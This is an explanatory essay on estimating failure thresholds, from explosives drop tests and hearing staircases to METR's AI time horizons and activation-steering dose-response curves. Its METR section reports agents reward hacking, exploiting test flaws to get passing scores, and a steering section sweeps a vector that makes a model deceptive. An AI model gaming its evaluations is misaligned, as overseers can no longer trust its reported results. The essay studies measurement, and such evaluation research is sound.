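A search through a program's history looks for the one change that broke a test, but in many systems the chance of failing rises gradually with the stress level. If a car crashes on 12 per cent of runs at 18 m/s, 50 per cent at 20 m/s and 88 per cent at 22 m/s, the tester has to choose which failure probability defines the threshold. Engineers testing explosives in the 1940s chose 50 per cent. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, now looks for the same point in AI agents, with task length as the stress level.

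### The up-and-down test

To measure how sensitive an explosive is to impact, testers drop a weight on small samples of it. At the same height, some samples explode and others don't. In 1948 Wilfrid Dixon and Alexander Mood described a simple way to run and analyse such tests. The tester uses a new sample for each drop, lowering the height by one step after an explosion and raising it by one step otherwise.

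The table shows a short test that starts at 40 cm and moves in steps of 5 cm.

| Drop | Height (cm) | Result | Next height (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | explosion | 35 |
| 2 | 35 | explosion | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | none | 35 |
| 4 | 35 | none | 40 |
| 5 | 40 | explosion | 35 |
| 6 | 35 | explosion | 30 |
| 7 | 30 | none | 35 |
| 8 | 35 | explosion | 30 |
| 9 | 30 | explosion | 25 |
| 10 | 25 | none | 30 |

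One of three samples exploded at 30 cm, and three of four exploded at 35 cm. Unlike bisection, the up-and-down test never discards part of the range, so an unlucky result adds only a few drops.

Dixon and Mood estimate the 50 per cent point from the rarer outcome, which here is the four drops without an explosion. The average height of those drops is 30 cm. The tester moved up 5 cm after each one, so the tester adds half a step and gets 32.5 cm, the average midpoint of the upward moves. If explosions are rarer, the tester subtracts half a step from the average height of the explosions. Using the rarer outcome limits the harm from a bad starting height. For example, starting at 60 cm would add several explosions on the way down, but no extra drops without an explosion.

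The test settles near the 50 per cent point because that is the only height at which moves up and down are equally likely. Suppose 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of samples explode at five successive heights, and the tester repeats the end heights instead of leaving the range. Over a long test, moves from the first height to the second must equal moves back, to within one. The test moves up after 90 per cent of drops at the first height and down after 30 per cent at the second, so the second must get about three times as many drops. The same calculation for each neighbouring pair gives shares of about 8, 25, 34, 25 and 8 per cent. About five drops in six are therefore at the three middle heights, wherever the test began.

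This method, which many testers call a staircase, can also find a failure band that bisection misses. In the earlier example, where a system failed from 0.30 to 0.35 and again from 0.70, a staircase that starts at 0 and climbs in steps of 0.04 fails on its ninth test, at 0.32, and then alternates between 0.28 and 0.32. It finds the band only because it starts below it and its step is narrower than the band. If it started at 0.50, it would climb to 0.70 and then alternate between 0.66 and 0.70.

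A 50 per cent point could mean that every sample has an even chance of exploding at that height, or that half the samples always explode there and the other half never do. Each sample is dropped only once, so the results look the same in both cases. With an AI system, a tester can usually repeat the same test and find out which is true.

### Aiming at other failure rates

A safety tester often cares more about the level at which 10 per cent of runs fail than the level at which half do. Hearing and vision researchers solved a similar problem in the 1960s by changing the rule for raising or lowering the test level. In a common hearing test, the sound gets quieter after two correct answers in a row and louder after one wrong answer. If the listener answers correctly with probability p, the probability of two correct answers in a row is p². The test settles at the volume where p² = 0.5, so p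 ≈ 0.71.

A higher stress level for an AI system corresponds to a quieter sound in a hearing test. The tester raises the stress after k passes in a row and lowers it after any failure. The test settles at the stress level that gives qᵏ = 0.5, where q is the probability that the system passes a single trial.

| Passes in a row before raising the stress | Failure probability where the test settles | Average runs per move at that point |
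|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 29% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 21% | 2.4 |
| 7 | 9.4% | 5.3 |
| 14 | 4.8% | 10 |
| 69 | 1.0% | 50 |

A randomised rule can target any failure rate below 50 per cent. The tester always lowers the stress after a failure, but after a pass they raise it only with probability b and otherwise repeat the level. Moves up and down balance when p = b(1 − p), where p is now the failure probability. For a target of 10 per cent, b is 1/9.

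Many researchers get an estimate from a staircase by averaging the levels at which the test changed direction. This is easy but biased, and it leaves out most of the runs. Fitting a curve to all the results usually gives a better estimate.

### The logistic response curve

The *logistic* curve is the most common choice. It gives the failure probability at stress level x as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − θ))).

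The location, θ, is the stress level at which half the runs fail. The slope, β, controls how quickly failures become more common as stress increases. The car at the start of this section has θ = 20 m/s and β = 1 per m/s. A computer fits the curve by looking for the θ and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

Once the tester has both numbers, the curve gives the threshold for any failure probability:

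x = θ + (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p)).

The car's 10 per cent point is 20 − 2.2 = 17.8 m/s. With half the slope it would be 15.6 m/s, although the 50 per cent point would still be 20 m/s. A tester who wants a low failure rate therefore needs a good estimate of the slope as well as the 50 per cent point, and has to rely on the curve's assumed shape further from its centre.

Runs near the 50 per cent point give the most information about its location, θ, because a run's information about θ is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. If the slope is known and every run is at the 50 per cent point, the standard error of θ after n runs is about 2/(β√n). For the car, 100 runs give a standard error of 0.2 m/s.

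### Letting the curve choose the next test

QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983 for vision experiments, uses an assumed curve to choose each test. It treats the curve's slope as known and, like the noisy binary search for a broken change, keeps a probability for each of the curve's possible locations. It runs each trial at the currently most probable location.

In QUEST, the size of each update also depends on how far the tested speed is above or below each candidate threshold. If the car fails at 20 m/s and the tester assumes a slope of β = 1, QUEST multiplies the probability of a threshold at 18 m/s by 0.88, one at 20 m/s by 0.50 and one at 22 m/s by 0.12. A failure far above the supposed threshold changes the probabilities very little, because it was likely under almost every candidate. If the real curve is much shallower than assumed, QUEST treats each run as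 stronger evidence than it is and reports too narrow a margin of error.

Barry Neyer's 1994 test also estimates the slope. Neyer designed it to avoid wasting explosives samples, which cost money. It begins with a search much like bisection, which continues until at least one sample has failed at a lower level than one that passed. Without this overlap, a vertical step fits the results perfectly, so the slope has no finite estimate. Once the results overlap, a program picks the level whose result should most improve the estimates of location and slope together. Testing only at the 50 per cent point gives almost no information about the slope. If sensitivities follow a bell curve, as Neyer assumed, the best levels are those at which about 13 and 87 per cent of samples respond.

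### Failures at easy levels

People in hearing tests sometimes miss an obvious sound because they blink, cough or press the wrong button. These *lapses* can badly distort a fitted curve. If a logistic curve predicts a failure rate of 0.1 per cent at an easy level and one of ten runs there fails, that result is about 39 times more probable under a curve that predicts 10 per cent. The fitted curve therefore becomes flatter, which raises the failure rate it predicts at that level.

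To see how this affects a threshold, suppose 5 per cent of the car's runs fail for a reason unrelated to speed, such as a software fault, and the tester has results only at 10 and 19 m/s. The failure rates at those speeds are 5 per cent and 31 per cent, and a logistic curve can pass exactly through both points.

| Failure probability | True speed (m/s) | Speed from the fitted curve (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
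| 20% | 18.3 | 16.6 |
| 50% | 19.9 | 22.5 |

The flattened curve puts the 20 per cent point too low and the 50 per cent point too high. Tests above 20 m/s would correct most of the error in the 50 per cent point. The tester can also add a term for lapses to the curve, so that the failure rate levels off at a few per cent instead of zero.

### METR's time horizon

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of how difficult a task an agent can handle, called the *50 per cent time horizon*. This is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Task length, which serves as the stress level, is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the agent takes.

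The original set had 170 tasks. In 66 of them, a software developer makes a single small decision in 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from the HCAST collection and take people between a minute and 30 hours. Most of the rest came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. It estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no successful times.

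Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues turned every score into a pass or a fail, then fitted a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length. For a task of length t, an agent with horizon h succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

At t = h this is one half. To estimate the uncertainty, they used a *bootstrap*, which repeats the fit on new datasets drawn at random from the existing one. They made 10,000 of these datasets, each by drawing families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then individual runs. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of the results.

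The horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for its o3 model in 2025. Over those six years it doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days.

The horizon for 80 per cent success was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, h. On the logistic curve it equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a horizon one-fifth of h implies β = 0.86. By the same curve, o3 would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of about 32 seconds, but that figure depends heavily on the curve's shape. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also works from METR's results, and takes the 80 per cent horizon to be a quarter of h. If success had a half-life, halving with every extra h minutes of task length, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of h, and o3's 99 per cent horizon would be 96 seconds.

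METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the answer.

### A fixed set of tasks instead of a search

METR gives every agent the same tasks, regardless of what it has passed or failed so far, and fits a curve to the results instead of searching adaptively. Many of the runs therefore provide little information about the horizon. On o3's fitted curve, a 30-second task provides about one twenty-sixth as much information about the curve's location as a two-hour task, and the 66 shortest tasks are all 30 seconds or less.

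A fixed set of tasks has advantages that justify the waste. In an adaptive search, each test depends on the previous result, so the runs must happen one after another, and an agent's run can take hours. With a fixed set, METR can start about 1,000 runs at once. In principle they finish in a day, though restarts and checks extend the work to a week or two. A fixed set also makes comparisons fairer. If the two-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every agent's horizon comes out too long, but the ratio between two agents' horizons changes much less. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate of horizons than in any single horizon.

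Repeating a task improves the estimate of the 50 per cent point less than adding a new task does. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes therefore mostly reflects a mix of tasks it can do and tasks it can't, as if some explosive samples always went off and others never did.

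Running each task eight times improves the estimate of the average success rate much less than spending the same number of runs on different tasks. If an agent always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on another third, and has an even chance on the rest, two thirds of the variation in a single result comes from which task it is, and repeats can't reduce that part. Running 30 tasks from this mix eight times each, for a total of 240 runs, then estimates the average success rate about as precisely as running 42 different tasks once each.

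### Longer tasks are harder only on average

A time horizon has a clear meaning only if success falls as tasks get longer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) formally assume that an agent's average chance of success across all tasks of length t strictly decreases as t grows. Some longer tasks can still be easier than some shorter ones, as is the case in METR's data.

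RE-Bench is a good example, because METR rates all of its tasks at eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 0, 25, 25, 50 and 100 per cent of its runs on the five RE-Bench tasks in the current set. Its successor, Opus 4.6, scored at least 86 per cent on the four tasks where Opus 4.5 had fallen short of 100 per cent. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) left out all publicly available tasks, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the success is real.

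Tasks differ in more than length. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones for "messiness", which includes features such as limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that some simple spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for AI, while other tasks would take people extremely long but AI very little time.

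Even average difficulty rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A small improvement can therefore raise an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but raising it tenfold again, to 5 hours, takes a much larger one. A threshold between 2 and 30 minutes is also hard to locate, as it is on any nearly flat response curve.

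Nguyen and Fithian did not allow their curve to rise as tasks got longer. If success rose somewhere between 2 and 30 minutes, their curve would probably have a flat stretch there, so their result can't settle whether average success ever rises with task length. METR also tried two smoothing methods without this restriction. One of them, a local regression, predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the standard curve.

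The stress level, here the task's length, is also uncertain. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of its own guesses within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian count 29 per cent of the 228 tasks as relying on an expert's value. These errors mix easier and harder tasks at each recorded length, which flattens the curve. METR tried to correct for them by adding more noise, measuring the effect and extrapolating backwards. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50 per cent horizon by 36 per cent and raised the 80 per cent horizon by 9 per cent, but METR regards the size of the correction as very uncertain.

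### When an agent passes nearly every task

A bracket needs a level at which the system fails, and in 2026 METR began to run out of tasks hard enough to provide one. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models on it. Most of the new estimates fell within the models' earlier intervals. But no task in the set takes a person longer than about 30 hours, and few come close. Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, with an upper end longer than any task in the set. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the benchmark being nearly saturated.

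If an agent passed every run, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite, because making h larger would always bring the predicted success rates closer to 100 per cent. If it passed nearly every run, there would be too few failures on long tasks to locate the 50 per cent point, so the estimate would depend on extending the curve's slope from the shorter tasks.

METR demonstrated this with Opus 4.6's results by changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success and fitting the curve again. Although the agent's record had only improved, its 50 per cent horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Both changes occurred because the new curve was steeper, and they are the opposite of what lapses did to the car's thresholds.

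Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raises 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. One alternative gives every agent the same slope, which keeps a few odd failures from flattening one agent's curve. It predicted results on unseen tasks better than any other method METR tried, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian started from the shared slope and improved on it with a flexible curve, also shared by all agents. METR had earlier tried a separate flexible curve for each agent, without success.

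Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A tester in this position can still report a lower limit for the threshold, but someone has to make harder tests to find the threshold itself.

METR updated its task set in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks restore an upper end to the bracket. However, the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, because paying several people to spend weeks on each task would be very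 expensive. Some of the uncertainty has therefore moved from the agent's success rate to the stress scale, which here is task length.

### Disputes over the human times and the results

METR's calculation uses the times of people who finished a task and ignores those who gave up or failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR had already listed this among the changes it had not yet been able to make. Because the correction for noisy task lengths lowers recent horizons, it is hard to say whether the published figures are too high or too low. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be checked with the public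 data.

Some of the recorded successes are also false. An agent can get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work, which is called *reward hacking*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, then has several people review the ones it flags. Any it misses distort the estimate most among the longest tasks, where a handful of tasks determine the horizon.

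The sharpest criticism concerns how well a horizon predicts AI performance on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the extrapolated ones were between 6 and 9 hours.

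METR had already warned on its page against reading its horizons this way. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs have none of these features. Its human times come from people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. If the same ratio held inside OpenAI and Google, it would explain much, but not all, of Naam's gap. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten, so a horizon from one set of tasks can't serve as a threshold for another.

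A program can't score some kinds of work as a pass or a fail. For the November update, METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged the results. Faisal reports that the staff found none good enough to use, although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". METR has only a few such tasks and relies on people to judge them, so it has too little data to fit a curve.

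## Steering language models: when more force produces less effect

METR has to estimate a task's length from the times people take, but in *activation steering* the tester sets the stress level exactly. The method changes a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed set of numbers, multiplied by a chosen strength, to its internal activity while it writes. The strength is the stress level, and the tester can change it while leaving everything else alone, so steering is a clean test of whether the response is monotone. Often the response is not monotone, and the model first shows more of the intended trait as the strength grows and then less.

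### Adding a vector

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, through a stack of layers, and turns the final state into a probability for every possible next token. To steer a model towards flattery, for example, researchers collect answers that flatter and answers that don't, and average each group's hidden states at one layer. They subtract the non-flattering average from the flattering one to get the steering vector, v. While the model writes, they replace each hidden state h at that layer with h + αv. The multiplier α, called the steering strength, is the stress level.

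Raising the steering strength α moves the hidden state along a straight line, so a sweep over α is a line test, and the model's response need not be monotone in α.

A steering strength also means little unless the vector is specified. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of building steering vectors. On two of their three models, vectors built one way needed strengths about 20 times as large as those built the other way to produce a similar effect.

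### The trait fades while coherence keeps falling

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, talking like a pirate, imitating Marie Curie and writing in capitals. They built each steering vector from 200 examples and tried strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

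The average trait score rose at first, peaked at low to moderate steering strengths, and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, nearly to zero at high strengths. Scores for a few behaviours, mostly formatting, kept rising as steering got stronger.

The shape of these curves is better established than the ranking of the behaviours. In the sweep over strengths, personas such as the pirate reached higher peaks than personality traits. But in the study's comparison with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 and personas 67.1.

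Fan and colleagues separated the two ways in which steering can go wrong. They generated 1.4 million answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts, and had a judge model put each answer into one of three groups. An under-steered answer lacks the concept, an over-steered one no longer addresses the prompt coherently, and a successful one includes the concept and still makes sense. As the strength grew, the under-steered share only fell and the over-steered share only rose. The three shares add up to 1, so

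success = 1 − under-steered − over-steered.

As steering strength increases, success rises while the under-steered share shrinks faster than the over-steered share grows, and falls once the over-steered share grows faster. Each edge of the successful range therefore has its own monotone outcome, under-steering at the lower edge and over-steering at the upper edge, at least on average over many prompts. A single prompt may behave differently.

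*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three other dose-response shapes among five traits of one model. Two traits strengthened with the dose up to a sharp cliff, and two only weakened as the dose increased. The fifth trait was eagerness to use tools. Steering it at middle strengths made performance worse, while high strengths pushed the model into a new, stable way of behaving.

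Some reported peaks rest on very few answers. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) measured how often a 70-billion-parameter model corrected itself while steering pushed it off topic. The rate peaked at middle steering strengths, at 1.0 per cent of about 226 answers, or two or three answers.

### Why most words peak and a few keep rising

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain the rise and fall with a simplified language model. Each context (the text so far) has its own hidden state, rather than one computed by a stack of layers, and one linear step turns that state into a score for every token. They divide the vocabulary into separate concepts, let each context contain tokens from only one concept, and assume the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

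Each token z then has a *log-odds* value, M(z). It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the token is after text that shows the trait than after text that doesn't. Steering multiplies each token's probability p(z) by e^(αM(z)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(z, α) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens z′.

A token gains probability as long as its M is higher than the average M of the steered distribution. But steering keeps raising that average, because it moves probability towards tokens with a high M. Sooner or later the average overtakes almost every token, which then starts to lose probability. The theorem states the result exactly:

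- Target tokens with the highest M of all rise at every strength.
- Tokens outside the target concept with the lowest M fall at every strength.
- Every token with an M in between rises to a single peak and then falls. (The peak may lie at a negative strength, in which case the token only falls as α grows from zero.)

Suppose someone is steering a model towards joy, and the next token can be "table" (M = −1), "happy" (M = 1) or "joyful" (M = 3).

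| Strength | "table" | "happy" | "joyful" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 22% | 6% | 28% |
| 1 | 41% | 34% | 25% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% | 58% | 87% |
| 2 | 2% | 15% | 82% | 98% |
| 2.5 | 0.4% | 6% | 93% | 99.6% |

The average M starts at −0.76 and reaches 1 at a strength of about 1.12, where "happy" peaks. Beyond that point, "joyful" displaces it. "Happy" exceeds 20 per cent only within a band of strengths, from a little under 0.5 to somewhere between 1.5 and 2.

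The last column never falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of the target concept as a whole always increases with strength. Bas and Novak's trait scores did fall, but most of this disagreement is probably because the two groups measured different things. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested real models, they told the judge to count any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. An answer consisting of "joyful" repeated a hundred times would pass. Bas and Novak's judge scored each answer against a rubric written for the trait, and a string of repeated words is unlikely to score well on that.

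With the permissive judge, the share of answers showing the concept mostly rose along an S-shaped curve. In some cases it rose, dipped and rose again, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced one such dip to the judge's mistakes. They were steering a small model towards "evil", and at low strengths it produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. Giving the judge examples of what not to count removed most of the spike at low strengths. A tester who finds a failure band should therefore read some of the answers inside it before concluding that the band is real.

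The theory also explains why relevance collapses. Real language models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before computing the next token. If αv is much larger than everything else in the state, only the direction of v remains after rescaling, and the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt.

Damage to the model's predictions is a better candidate for bisection. Researchers measure it by *cross-entropy*, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. When the steering strength α is near zero, cross-entropy grows in proportion to α², whether the tester steers towards the trait or away from it. In the simplified model, cross-entropy is a convex function of α with its minimum at zero, so it never falls as α moves further from zero. In eleven real models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise near zero, followed by a plateau at high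 strengths.

### One search, two outcomes

Suppose a tester steers a model towards deception and wants to know the steering strength, α, at which it becomes deceptive and the strength at which it stops making sense. A trait score of 50 or more counts as the first kind of failure, and a coherence score below 75 counts as the second. Let coherence be 100/(1 + (α/8)⁴), which falls steadily from 100 as α increases. The answer must be both deceptive and intelligible to score on the trait, so let the trait score be the coherence score multiplied by 1/(1 + (4/α)⁴), or by 0 at α = 0.

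The tester bisects on coherence, starting with strengths of 0 and 20.

| Strength | Coherence | Coherence verdict | Trait score | Trait verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | pass | 0 | pass |
| 20 | 2.5 | fail | 2.5 | pass |
| 10 | 29.1 | fail | 28.3 | pass |
| 5 | 86.8 | pass | 61.6 | fail |
| 7.5 | 56.4 | fail | 52.2 | fail |
| 6.25 | 72.9 | fail | 62.4 | fail |
| 5.625 | 80.4 | pass | 64.0 | fail |
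| 5.9375 | 76.7 | pass | 63.6 | fail |
| 6.0938 | 74.8 | fail | 63.1 | fail |

The search ends with a bracket from 5.94 to 6.09, which contains the true threshold of 6.08. A search on the trait score would have stopped after two runs, because the model passes at both 0 and 20. A tester who took those two passes as evidence of safety would miss a failure band from 4.15 to 7.72. The two searches use the same model, vector and strengths and differ only in the outcome they measure, which determines whether bisection can start.

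The coherence search also found the brackets that the trait search lacked. The trait passes at 0 and fails at 5, which brackets the lower edge of the band, and it fails at 7.5 and passes at 10, which brackets the upper edge.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, used bisection to compare steering methods at equal coherence, since a method can always strengthen a trait by producing worse text. For each method, they searched strengths from 0 to 10 for the point where average coherence was 80, stopping when the bracket was 0.01 wide. They then interpolated the trait score between the coherence levels just above and just below 80.

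The result depends heavily on how much coherence the tester requires. With ordinary steering of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the average trait score was 74.8 at a coherence of 80. The steered model's score was 34.8 at the coherence it reached when Heyman and Vandeputte used a prompt instead of a vector.

A bracket 0.01 wide probably overstates the precision. Each average came from 200 randomly sampled answers. If individual coherence scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. If coherence also fell by 10 points per unit of strength near the target, the corresponding error in strength would be about 0.14, or 14 times the width of the final bracket.

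### A nearly steady response on mathematics problems

Steering doesn't always produce a rise and fall over the range tested. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, steered a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their vectors represented reflection, the moments when a model writes "wait" or "verify" and goes back over its work. Positive strengths encourage reflection and negative ones suppress it. They measured accuracy on 500 mathematics problems, and one of the vectors gave these results:

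| Strength | −100 | −50 | −20 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.6 | 34.8 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 3.8 |

Accuracy falls at every step except from 0 to 1, where it rises by 0.8 points. This is four problems out of 500, less than half the standard error of a single accuracy figure. A tester could use bisection to find the strength at which accuracy drops to 10 per cent, which lies between 20 and 50.

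Part of the slope may come from the test's limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, because a model that reflects less is more likely to finish within the limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unsteered model solved 60.8 per cent of the problems, and suppressing reflection at −100 raised this to 73.4 per cent, a much smaller relative improvement.

The best result is also at the edge of the sweep. Accuracy has to stop rising somewhere below −100, and it will fall if very strong suppression ruins the text, as very strong steering generally does. The table may therefore show only one side of a peak. That doesn't matter to a tester who only needs strengths between −100 and 70, because bisection requires monotonicity only inside the range it searches. However, testing nine strengths can't rule out a narrow band between them where the trend reverses.

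### How researchers choose a strength

Most researchers want the strength that works best, and they usually find it with a grid. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tuned vectors for 36 writing styles in two stages:

1. They tried strengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at each of two layers, and kept the setting with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75.
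2. They then tried strengths up to 0.5 on either side of that setting, in steps of 0.1, and chose again by the same rule.

The search tests at most 20 settings and stops early if one reaches a trait score of 90 with enough coherence. But it judges each setting on only five questions, so chance could easily push an average near the limit of 75 to the wrong side. The fine stage also looks only near the coarse winner, so it would miss a narrow peak elsewhere.

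If the trait score has a single peak, a tester can find it by testing fewer settings. They test two strengths inside the range and discard the part of the range beyond the lower-scoring one, since the peak can't be there. The best-known version, golden-section search, shrinks the range to 0.618 of its length per run and would narrow a range of 20 to 0.1 in about 12 runs. The comparisons are unreliable when the scores are nearly equal, which happens near the peak and also far from it, where both scores are close to zero.

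Other researchers look for the highest strength at which a model still works acceptably. Bisection would suit finding this threshold if the damage never decreases as strength increases. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a sweep over 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75, for each of 40 internal features of a model. The researchers kept the highest strength at which the incoherence score was no more than 10 per cent. Bisection over the same strengths would take four tests per feature, or 160 in total instead of 600. The full sweep, however, would show whether the model failed at some strength and recovered at a higher one.

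*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts at a strength of 15 and steps down by one until the model stops repeating itself, then averages the resulting strengths over a set of sample problems. The average can be too strong for some problems. For example, if half of them tolerate a strength of 4 and half tolerate 12, the average of 8 is too strong for the first half.

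Such differences may be unavoidable. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that each input has its own ideal direction, leading from its current hidden state to one that expresses the concept fluently. A vector built from averages also pushes the state sideways, which can help or hinder the concept. Under their assumptions, a tester can work out the size of the sideways push but not whether it will help. A threshold measured on one prompt may therefore be wrong for the next, even with the same model and vector.

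Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to reduce the number of tokens needed to search prompt by prompt. It predicted from the first few tokens whether an answer would be under-steered, successful or over-steered. They then generated full answers at only the most promising strengths, up to a limit of 20, and stopped at the first success. This method found a working strength about 98 per cent as often as trying every strength, and generated about 11 per cent as many tokens. Trying strengths in ascending order and stopping at the first success is simpler, but used about two and a half times as many tokens as the classifier method.

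### Detecting noise in a model's own activity

Researchers can also add random noise to a model's hidden activity instead of a meaningful vector. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested whether eight open models could detect it. They showed a model two sentences, disturbed its activity while it processed one of them, and asked it which one. The disturbance was either *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen numbers in the activity to zero, or *Gaussian noise*, which adds a small random amount to every number.

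With no disturbance, a model that guesses between the two sentences is right half the time. As the disturbance grew, all eight models reached an accuracy of about 80 per cent or more, and most reached 100. Olmo3.1-32B started well below 50 per cent because at low noise levels it answered "neither", which the researchers counted as wrong.

Fornasiere and colleagues defined the lower limit of detection as the last noise level before accuracy moved away from 50 per cent. By that definition Olmo has no lower limit, because its accuracy is already far from 50 per cent at the lowest levels. They therefore ignored "neither" and compared only the scores the model gave to the two sentences, which put the lower limit for dropout at a rate of 0.26. A tester who instead looked for the point where accuracy reaches 75 per cent could have kept the original scoring, since Olmo's accuracy starts below 75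 per cent and ends above it.

For the upper limit, they used a different outcome, much as the tester in the deception example used coherence. They again disturbed one of two sentences, but asked an easy question about the sentences' content, such as which one was about animals. Every model answered perfectly at first and got worse as the disturbance grew. The upper limit was the last level before accuracy dropped below 95 per cent, which was 0.66 for Olmo and dropout.

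Between these limits, they showed each model a single sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it. For five of the models, the share of "yes" answers roughly followed an S-shaped curve. With no disturbance, no model said "yes" more than 12.6 per cent of the time, and at the highest level of Gaussian noise most said "yes" at least 95.9 per cent of the time. Control questions with a known answer, such as whether the sentence was in French, showed that the noise wasn't making the models say "yes" to everything.

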